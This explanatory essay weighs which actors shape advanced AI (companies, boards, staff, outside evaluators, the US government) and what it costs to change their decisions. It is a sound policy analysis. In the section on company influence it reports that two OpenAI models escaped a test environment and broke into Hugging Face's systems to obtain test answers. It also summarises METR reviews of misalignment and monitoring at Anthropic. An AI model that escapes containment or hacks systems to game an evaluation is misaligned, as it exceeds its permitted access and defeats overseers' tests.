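# Which actors have the most influence over advanced AI, and what it costs to change what they do

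## What counts as an influential actor, and what it costs to change one

AI governance is the study and shaping of the laws, policies, norms and institutions that affect how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of the field concerns advanced AI, meaning today's most capable general-purpose systems and the more capable ones that may follow. A few frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train these systems. Governments set rules for the companies, investors fund the work, and a small number of suppliers make the chips. Anyone who wants to change how advanced AI is developed and used has limited money and time, so they have to choose which of these actors to try to influence.

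One proposal is to find the few people and bodies with disproportionate influence over advanced AI and change what they do. This could be an effective strategy, depending on the costs. The candidates include the largest technology investors, heads of government, regulators, the officials who buy AI for governments, the representatives who sit on standard-setting bodies, Google DeepMind's safety team, and the director of AI policy work at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. An individual engineer can also count, if she is the one who decides whether to run a piece of code or stop to fix an error in it.

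Advanced AI results from a long series of human actions, many of them by people who don't intend to build it. Each action depends on the person's incentives, beliefs, skills and surroundings, which other people can change. A colleague who speaks to an engineer just before she runs the code may change that one action a great deal, while a campaign to promote a book about AI risk may change thousands of actions slightly. Some actions matter far more than others, but this alone doesn't show that effort aimed at the people who take them will go further, because that also depends on how hard those people are to influence.

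### Actors, decisions, levers and pathways

*Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a literature review for the Institute for Law & AI, provides the most useful vocabulary for this. A key actor is a person or body whose key decisions significantly shape the outcomes from advanced AI, either directly or by strongly affecting what other actors decide. A key decision is a choice, or series of choices, that affects those outcomes and is hard to reverse. A lever is a tool that a key actor can use to shape AI itself, the conditions for governing it, or other key actors' choices. Laws, contracts and release decisions are all levers. A pathway to influence is a way for someone else, who may have no levers, to get a key actor to use its levers differently, such as lobbying, giving expert advice, suing, or taking a job inside the organisation.

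The definitions of key actor and key decision each use the other term, so in practice it is easier to start from the decision and ask who makes it. Requiring that the decision be hard to reverse also considerably reduces the number of decisions that qualify. For example, a company that sells access to a model over the internet can withdraw it the next day, but a company that publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot get the copies back.

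The same tool can be a lever for one party and a pathway for another. For example, Maas lists regulation both as a lever that governments hold and as a pathway to influence over AI companies. This is reasonable because most key actors are also trying to influence other key actors.

### Direct and indirect influence, offices and people

A company that decides to release a model has direct influence on what follows. A government that sets the rule for releases has indirect influence, through the company. Indirect influence can be hard to gauge. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). The review was voluntary, and the government had no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times,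 *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The companies formally kept the decision, but a company that expects trouble if it skips a voluntary review may treat it as compulsory. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's framework as a "de facto" licensing system. The administration still had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

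It also helps to distinguish an office from the person who holds it. The office carries legal powers, while the person brings views, contacts and more or less willingness to use those powers. Sometimes a different office makes the real decision. The US government's centre for AI safety, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026 PBS News, in *AP sources* (2026), reported that its staff were informally reporting to a White House office. Someone who relied on the organisation chart and spent a year getting to know the Commerce Department might therefore have missed the people making the decisions.

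There is good evidence that contacts are tied to particular people rather than to the posts they hold. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) examines lobbyists who had worked in a US senator's office. When that senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24%. The fall was immediate and long-lasting, and it was larger for more senior senators. Somebody else now held the seat, so the clients had evidently been paying for access to the senator who left. But revenue reflects what clients believed the access was worth, so the study doesn't show whether the access changed any law.

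There is less evidence about AI decision makers in particular. *Levers of Power in the Field of AI* (Mackenzie, Punj and Perez, 2025) used personalised questionnaires to ask people in academia, government, business and civil society how they exercise power over AI in their institutions. It describes that power as shaped jointly by personal agency, the organisation's own logic and the wider institutional setting. Because the study relies on people's descriptions of their own influence and ends with hypotheses for others to test, it gives some reason to distinguish a person's influence from that of their office, but doesn't establish which matters more.

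The table below lists the main kinds of actor, with one lever for each. Most of it follows Maas, who has no separate categories for investors or government buyers. Maas lists shareholders among the actors inside a company, and procurement among the levers of legislatures.

| Kind of actor | Examples | One lever |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | Deciding when to release a model |
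| Investors | Venture capital firms, large shareholders | Voting out a chief executive |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | NVIDIA (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacture), ASML (chipmaking machines), Amazon Web Services | Limiting supply at a chokepoint |
| Heads of government | The US president | Executive orders |
| Legislatures | US Congress, European Parliament | Licensing laws |
| Regulators | National AI and competition agencies | Enforcement decisions |
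| Courts | US Supreme Court | Rulings on who is liable for harm |
| Government buyers | Procurement officials | Safety conditions in contracts |
| Standard-setting bodies | ISO (international), CEN and CENELEC (European) | Technical safety standards |
| International organisations | United Nations, OECD | Convening negotiations |
| AI researchers | Universities, the NeurIPS conference | Norms about what to publish |
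| Civil society and media | Human Rights Watch, newspapers | Investigations and lawsuits |

Maas warns that the importance of each actor differs greatly between worldviews. Lists of key actors also go out of date quickly. The 2023 review lists Adept and Inflection among the leading firms pursuing general AI, but a year later their founders had left for Amazon and Microsoft. The review does not name DeepSeek, a Chinese company that began work that year, although it allows for future companies that nobody could yet identify. Anyone who spends years building a relationship with a key actor therefore risks finding that the actor no longer matters.

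### The basic ratio

Whether an actor is worth trying to change comes down to a ratio:

**value per unit of cost = S × Δp × (1 − a) ÷ C**

- S is what depends on the actor's decision, meaning how much better the outcome would be if the actor chose the better option over the worse one.
- Δp is the change in the chance that the actor chooses the better option, once somebody makes the effort.
- a is the share of that change that other people would have brought about anyway, so 1 − a is the share that would not have happened otherwise.
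- C is the cost of the effort.

This resembles the "importance, tractability and neglectedness" test that philanthropic funders use to compare causes. S corresponds to importance, Δp for a given C to tractability, and 1 − a to neglectedness.

An actor's influence affects the ratio only through S. Because the terms multiply, the ratio is zero for a very influential actor whom nobody can persuade, and also for one whom other groups would have persuaded anyway. Δp can also be negative if the effort provokes the actor into making a worse choice.

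For an actor with indirect influence, S has other chances folded into it. Suppose a government sets a rule for several companies. What depends on the rule is then

**S = q₁S₁ + q₂S₂ + …**

where S₁ is what depends on the first company's choice and q₁ is the amount by which the rule raises the chance that this company chooses well, and so on for each company. The formula makes the attraction of indirect influence plain, since one rule can reach every company at once. It also exposes the weakness. If companies ignore a voluntary rule, every q is close to zero, and it hardly matters how cheaply somebody persuaded the government to adopt it.

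One easy mistake with the ratio is to count the work of others twice. If a researcher has measured Δp against what would have happened without the effort, as a good experiment does, then Δp is already the counterfactual effect and a should be left out. Another is to confuse the average effect with the marginal one. A group deciding whether to spend another million dollars needs to know how much that million would change the probability, and the average over everything it has spent so far may be a poor guide.

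Nobody can precisely measure S for a decision about advanced AI, and informed people's guesses probably differ by orders of magnitude. The ratio is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for producing a number.

### What belongs in the cost

The easiest costs to count are financial, such as donations, advertisements, legal fees and salaries. Staff time deserves separate attention, because much of lobbying consists of doing work for the people being lobbied. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) models lobbying as a grant of policy information, political intelligence and labour to carefully selected legislators, whereas the usual models treat it as buying votes or persuading the undecided. If this model is right, a group that wants a legislator to take up AI has to supply much of the expertise itself. Few people can explain both how a frontier model works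 and how a committee amends a bill. When one of them spends a month on a legislator, the cost includes the work they could have done advising a regulator or inside a company, even if no money changes hands.

Getting access also takes money or time, whether a group pays a former staffer for introductions or has one of its own people spend years in a ministry. The lobbyists in the study by Blanes i Vidal and colleagues lost some of the value of their access overnight through no fault of their own. A group therefore needs new introductions after each election or change of chief executive. The change it wins needs upkeep too. If the change is a law, somebody may need to watch how the agency applies it and return when a later legislature wants to amend it.

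Political favours are harder to value in money. A minister who presses colleagues to accept a rule on model releases uses up goodwill they might have needed for another bill, and allies who vote for the rule will expect help in return. Because it is the minister who loses the goodwill, an outside group can easily overlook that loss until the minister declines to help again.

Opponents also respond to attempts to change what an actor does. In the United States, two networks of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, have taken opposite sides on AI regulation. NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms* reported that Leading the Future, on the industry's side, planned to spend over $100 million on the 2026 elections, and that Public First had pledged $50 million to support candidates who favour regulation. When one side's spending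 prompts the other to spend, the original money has less effect. An analyst can count this as a smaller Δp or a larger C, but not both.

The Effective Institutions Project, which works on improving decisions in powerful institutions, defines cost more narrowly. It counts only the investment and staff time that the user of its framework would itself add. This keeps comparisons between strategies simple, but favours and opponents' reactions then have to be counted elsewhere in the calculation.

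### Better by whose lights

S depends on what one means by a "better" decision, and people with opposite aims can use the same ratio. Leading the Future, for example, launched in 2025 with backing from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that it would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. Its spokesperson told NOTUS that it wanted a consistent national framework and wanted America to win the race with China. Someone with those aims would think a legislator who dropped a state safety bill had made the better decision.

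Alex Bores, the first candidate the network opposed, described its calculation to NOTUS in similar terms. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, an AI safety law in New York, and was running for Congress. He said $100 million was an insane amount for anyone to spend, but for these donors it was like a venture capital investment because the returns could be trillions. Bores was talking about his opponents in the middle of a campaign, and "trillions" was not a specific estimate, but the form of his argument is sound. If donors have enough at stake, even a small increase in the chance of a friendlier Congress would justify the expense. People on the other side can reason the same way about the harms they fear.

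### The rival views

Rhodes (2026) complains in *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* that the obvious candidates for the most influential actor all say someone or something else is in control. Company leaders say that only government can slow them down, the government says that the market will determine the pace, and both say that a race with China leaves them no choice. Almost all the foreign policy experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* agreed that AI companies are gaining power relative to the public sector, but the companies could still have less power than the public sector.

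Some people think AI companies have the most influence, because they choose what to train and release. Others think governments do, because a government can compel a company but not the reverse. It can also be argued that investors and chip suppliers have the most influence, because the companies depend on them. Another argument favors targeting standard-setting bodies and government buyers, on the grounds that they have less influence but are much easier to change. And some people reject the strategy of targeting powerful actors, either because they think competition leaves those actors little real choice or because they expect more from influencing many ordinary people.

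Much of this disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether other actors can bypass a key actor that changes course, and about how much freedom a chief executive or president has to act differently from whoever else might hold the job. They also disagree about how much a given amount of effort changes what each kind of actor does, whether someone else would have brought about that change anyway, and whether a promise lasts after the person who made it leaves.

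## The view that the AI companies decide

On this view, AI companies have the most influence because they make the first decisions. A frontier AI company chooses what to train, how much computing power goes to safety research, which tests a model has to pass, and whether to sell access to the model, publish its weights or keep it in-house. Other actors mostly respond to those choices. A legislature can forbid a release, but it can't train a safer model instead, and legislators usually learn that a model exists when the company announces it.

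Sometimes outsiders learn about a model only because something went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test they were taking. One of the two was an unreleased research model. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the research model. OpenAI had decided to build this model, how to test it and when to shut it down. A law that covered only public releases would not have applied, because OpenAI never intended to release the model.

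The companies also know things they don't publish. In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, an outside nonprofit evaluator, read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The two versions don't quite contradict each other, but a legislator who had only the public one would have been less worried.

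AI companies can also move faster than legislators. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. In between, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill they had designed for something else. This argument is weaker when a government can use powers it already has. Nolan describes how Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with US export controls.

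### What foreign policy experts expect

The most relevant survey is one that the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, ran between 30 April and 16 June 2026. The Council emailed its individual and corporate members and a network of foreign policy institutes around the world, according to Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. It received 362 responses, 237 of which covered every section. Among respondents who gave their location, 84% were in North America, and among those who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older.

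Nearly 70% of respondents expected frontier AI companies to gain more political leverage from AI than any other kind of nonstate actor. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, a shorter article on the results by Brandt and Segal, reports that 75% expected nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state by 2035. The first result only compares AI companies with other nonstate actors, such as banks and charities, so the second is more relevant. Brandt and Segal write that almost all respondents see the companies gaining power, but the 75% is the closest figure they give for this.

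Respondents disagreed about how many actors would be able to build frontier models in 2035, which matters more for the view that a few companies decide. A few actors was the answer of 46%, while 54% expected dozens. If the majority is right, each of today's leading companies will probably matter less. But the majority may partly reflect who answered. Only 32% of respondents aged 65 and over expected the ability to stay with a few actors, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Most respondents were also not specialists in the technology, with 39% rating themselves as familiar or deeply familiar with technical developments in AI.

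### Who can do what inside a company

Someone who wants to change what a company does has to reach particular people in it, and those people have quite different powers.

| Who | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Allocate staff and computing power, set release dates, make or drop commitments | The board can dismiss them, and staff can leave |
| Board | Dismiss the chief executive, refuse major deals | Directors rely on executives for information and on staff to keep the company running |
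| Safety team | Test models, build safeguards, recommend a delay | Executives control its resources and can usually overrule it |
| Ordinary staff | Refuse work, resign, speak publicly, report to regulators | The company can usually replace any one of them |
| Outside evaluator | Find problems and publish conclusions | The company controls access and need not follow the advice |

The chief executive has the most ways to change what the company does, but can also reverse an earlier decision. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both sides of an exchange in October 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered criticisms from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Amodei listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including delaying its Mythos model, blocking many biology requests and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Calvin had pointed out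 that the latest version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its promise to slow down or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about the risks, whatever its competitors did. Amodei said the change was necessary for flexibility. That may be right, but Anthropic could drop the promise without anyone's permission, and anyone who had worked to win it lost it.

A company's safety team knows more about safety than its other staff but has much less control over what the company does. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned the following May and said that it had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team. Leike took his skills to Anthropic, a competitor, which may have been the most effective use of his influence.

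### The price of a board seat

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker, recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and became one of two directors overseeing its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy wrote in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, and relatively little from how OpenAI used the money. It thought OpenAI might become extraordinarily important if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, and was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

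Besides the $30 million, Open Philanthropy committed a lot of its executive director's time, since Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. It could also have spent the money elsewhere. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI hardly needed the money and mainly benefited from the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. But OpenAI later put its total charitable donations at about $130 million, and this grant was almost a quarter of that. The money probably mattered more than Hoffman thought, which makes it more likely that the grant also helped OpenAI develop AI faster.

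Few others could have made the same purchase, because OpenAI had approached Open Philanthropy first and the two organisations had close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The same price is also no longer available. By October 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion, and $30 million is 0.006% of that.

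Whether it was a good purchase depends on quantities that nobody measured. Suppose the seat raised the chance that OpenAI would make some important decision well by one percentage point, and that nobody else would have done the same. To justify $30 million, the better choice had to be worth at least $3 billion. People who think advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe would readily accept that value, so they should instead ask whether the seat improved OpenAI's decisions at all, and whether the money sped up the thing they feared. Open Philanthropy planned to review whether the partnership had made concrete differences to what OpenAI did. That is the right test, but it is hard to apply because nobody can observe what the board would have discussed without Karnofsky.

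### Five days in November 2023

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the Amodeis had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board later that year. On 17 November 2023, she and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and two outside directors, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. The four directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board, but gave few details.

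OpenAI's nonprofit board had the formal power to remove Altman, since it controlled the company's commercial arm and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision shortly before the public did. Within three days, it had offered jobs to Altman and to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had resigned in protest. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. By 22 November, Altman had his job back and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had agreed to leave the board.

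The directors could remove the chief executive, but they couldn't keep the company going without its staff. It's unclear how much of the staff's power was their own. Microsoft's offer to hire them together made their threat to leave believable. They also had a financial reason to want Altman back, since investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. Staff and investors both wanted him back, so the episode can't show which group would have prevailed if they had disagreed. It does show that the two together can defeat a board with full legal authority in less than a week.

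The directors might have done better with more preparation. They had no permanent successor ready and never gave staff a convincing explanation. They also had poor information; Toner later said the board learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. Their defeat was only partial, because Altman stayed off the board until a law firm finished reviewing the dismissal in March 2024. Still, if Toner's place on the board counts as a result of the 2017 grant, the grant's most visible effect was Altman's dismissal, which the company reversed within five days and which led to Toner losing her seat.

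### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of several frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the companies could be close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then outgrow anyone's ability to control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask any company to slow down now.

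*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved that day, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A day later there were 1,224. About 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

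It cost little money to organise, but the organisers weakened the wording to get signatures. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" hid what many signatories feared. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was right, because it let people with different views sign.

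OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter almost immediately. Their endorsements are the clearest response to it, but weak evidence that staff persuaded their employers. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had already discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. Anthropic had called for a global mechanism for pausing AI development in June, before the letter existed. In terms of the basic ratio, *a* was high, because the companies would probably have said much of what they said afterwards even without the letter.

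Later events are even harder to credit to the employees' letter. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to work together to "pace the frontier". They used the employees' phrase but focused on the alarming behaviour of recent models. On 29 September, six US companies signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). By then, Amodei had publicly called for a slowdown and there had been more incidents, and any of these could have mattered more than the employees' letter. That letter probably gave politicians and executives a shared phrase and some cover for using it, but no public evidence shows that it changed a particular decision.

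Over 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter. They asked the board for something it could do that week and threatened to leave if it refused. In 2026, around 4% of the staff of the three largest contributors signed, and they made their request to a government without threatening anything. Another letter from early 2026 falls between the two. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that nearly a thousand employees had urged the two companies to resist military pressure for looser limits on the use of AI. Their employers could have agreed, but were reportedly negotiating to accept terms that Anthropic had refused. Staff seem to have most power when many of them are willing to quit over one specific decision, which probably doesn't happen often.

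### Influence through access

An outside evaluator can offer a judgment that other people trust more than the company's own, though it has no vote in the company's decisions and no way to threaten it. The best-documented example is METR's reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its models.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. They thought the claim was probably true, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made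 them think that its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have believed. They could reach that conclusion only because they had access to more than the public report.

The three reviewers worked under poor terms. They had seen little beyond Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions before publication. But an evaluator that knows a company can block its work may soften its criticism without being asked.

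Anthropic soon improved the terms. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the review, announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and had given up its veto over what METR publishes. Three weeks later, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI systems taking over AI research. METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR's accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Better access gave METR a firmer basis for its conclusions, but the public still could not check much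 of the evidence behind them.

The reviews' effects on Anthropic are harder to identify, but the clearest are on documents. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report counted a missing survey answer as a "no", among other problems, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's earlier work may have contributed to the wider access, but Anthropic attributed that access to a commitment Amodei made in September and to the White House accord. None of this shows that METR delayed a model or made one safer.

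Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a real check because it has too few staff, its employees have social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors. Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority, but its reviews can still be useful, because a regulator, investor or journalist can use a published criticism even if METR can't enforce it. METR's influence is then indirect and depends on whether someone who can put pressure on the company reads the review.

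### Reaching the people inside, and the risk of speeding things up

Most people will never hold a board seat or a METR laptop. They can still try to join a company, build something that it will use, persuade its staff, or change whom it can hire. Several of these also help the company to develop AI faster, so the basic ratio needs another term:

**value per unit of cost = (S × Δp × (1 − a) − H) ÷ C**

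H is the harm from any extra speed that the effort causes. If H is large enough, the effort does more harm than good, however cheap it is.

Joining a company takes years of a career, but an employee sees unpublished results and can influence decisions before anyone outside hears of them. Jobs at these companies are highly competitive, so the effect of joining is the difference between what the employee does and what the runner-up would have done. That reduces the benefit of joining, but it also reduces H, because the runner-up would have helped to build the models too. Over time, the job may change the employee's views more than the employee changes the company, especially if most of their savings are in its shares.

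Building tools from outside avoids some of this. An independent group can write software that monitors AI agents, or assemble a dataset for testing them, without taking a salary from an AI company. This mostly takes engineers' time, and the main risk is that the company never adopts the result. But if better monitoring makes a company comfortable giving its agents more freedom, the company may deploy them sooner.

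Persuasion looks cheapest, since a good paper on the weaknesses of a safety method costs little to circulate. But it requires expertise, and listeners may act on only half the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky has spent decades warning that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. In 2023, Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in building very capable AI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but if he was even partly right, H was very large in this case.

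Changing whom a company can hire is slower. Training programmes such as MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors, increase the number of applicants who care about safety. Open Philanthropy once gave $709,567 to extend that programme, and the OpenAI grant was about 42 times as large. Because the effect is spread over many people and several employers, it doesn't vanish when one director leaves. But a funder can't control where the graduates go, and some will end up making models more capable.

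Amodei would object to this way of counting H. He calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which a company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly, and he says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. Helping such a company stay ahead may justify some extra speed if competitors copy its safety practices, but not if they mostly copy its pace. OpenAI began with similar hopes, and Open Philanthropy shared them, which is partly why it gave OpenAI $30 million.

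## The view that governments decide

AI companies operate under laws that governments write and can change. On this view, heads of government, legislatures and regulators have more influence than the companies because only they can compel companies to act. A government can order a company to withdraw a model, fine it, stop its exports or break it up. A company also needs official approvals, such as permits for data centres and visas for foreign engineers.

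Some company leaders partly agree with this view. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for more government oversight, and Altman said that companies would need the US government's help with international coordination, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). A government can set one limit for all companies. Without such a limit, a company that slows down alone may just lose customers to a competitor, and companies that agree among themselves to slow down risk breaking competition law.

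### A letter from the Commerce Department

The clearest recent example of a government compelling an AI company is the export control order that led Anthropic to suspend two models in 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most advanced models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including, Anthropic said, its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that it did not require a general shutdown, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

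Two weeks later, the government let more than 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). It later lifted the restrictions on both models. In the meantime, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, limited access to a small group of vetted partners, and gave the authorities those partners' details. OpenAI may have had its own reasons to be careful, but it had just seen the government force a competitor's best models off the market. This suggests that the government's power to compel companies also affects those that never receive an order.

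Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in statute. According to *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026), it also thought the order might rest on a misunderstanding about security flaws in Fable 5. The government had not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted, so outsiders could not check its legal basis. The government could take the models away from users within a day, but doing so did not make the models safer.

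### Two surveys of the most important institutions

The Effective Institutions Project asked experts in its network to name the world's most important institutions, once for its 2022 analysis and again in the summer of 2024. The US federal government came first both times. People worried about AI gave that answer, as did specialists in global development and animal welfare and experts across the Global South. In 2024, nearly half of respondents put the president, Congress or both among their top five.

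This is fairly weak evidence about AI. The question covered every kind of issue, so a government that also controls nuclear weapons and a large aid budget could come first even if it had little influence over AI. The project drew respondents from its own network and did not report how many there were or how it chose them. It also advises donors who want to influence Washington, so it has some interest in the answer. Still, the agreement among people who work on such different problems is notable.

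In December 2024, the project went further and argued that AI policy was a top opportunity for influence under the incoming Trump administration, because the administration's approach was "especially fluid and open to input". It had moderate-to-high confidence in this view, but warned that any success might not last because the administration could suddenly reverse its decisions. Its best case included government audits of frontier models before release. In its worst case, opponents would brand anyone who argued for restraint as anti-American. By autumn 2026, something like both had happened. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had put top models through a voluntary government review, and Trump was saying that only China was happy about what he called a conspiracy against AI. The policy was fluid, as the project had said, but that didn't make it easy to influence.

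### What a president can do alone

Without a new vote in Congress, a US president can direct federal agencies, dismiss most of the people who run them, restrict exports under existing laws and negotiate with other heads of government. But a president can't create a new crime, spend money that Congress has refused or bind the next president. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight soon after returning to office in January 2025. He did not issue a fuller order of his own until June 2026.

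Over the following autumn, Trump's public position changed several times. On 14 September, he posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The same day, he said his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad or potentially bad things. At the end of the month, he hosted the heads of AI companies when they signed the White House accord.

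On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about the start of February 2027. Kupor told Axios that one outcome might be to divide AI regulation among agencies (Curi, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, 2026).

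In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

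Trump's tone changed more than his policy. In September he denied the danger, and by November he accepted that there was something to manage. But throughout the autumn he opposed strong rules, worried about falling behind China and kept his own freedom to intervene in particular cases. By late November, supporters of a licensing law had gained very little, though there was less reason than in September to worry that the government would stop reviewing models.

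### Talks with President Xi

Only governments can make agreements between countries, which is one of the best reasons to think they matter most. If US companies can't slow down for fear of China, Trump and Xi Jinping are the two people most able to remove that obstacle. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

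The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

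In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. Bessent's version would be much broader, but without a text neither side can hold the other to it. An incident channel could still be useful in a crisis, even if the two governments never agree to any limits.

### Who moved the president

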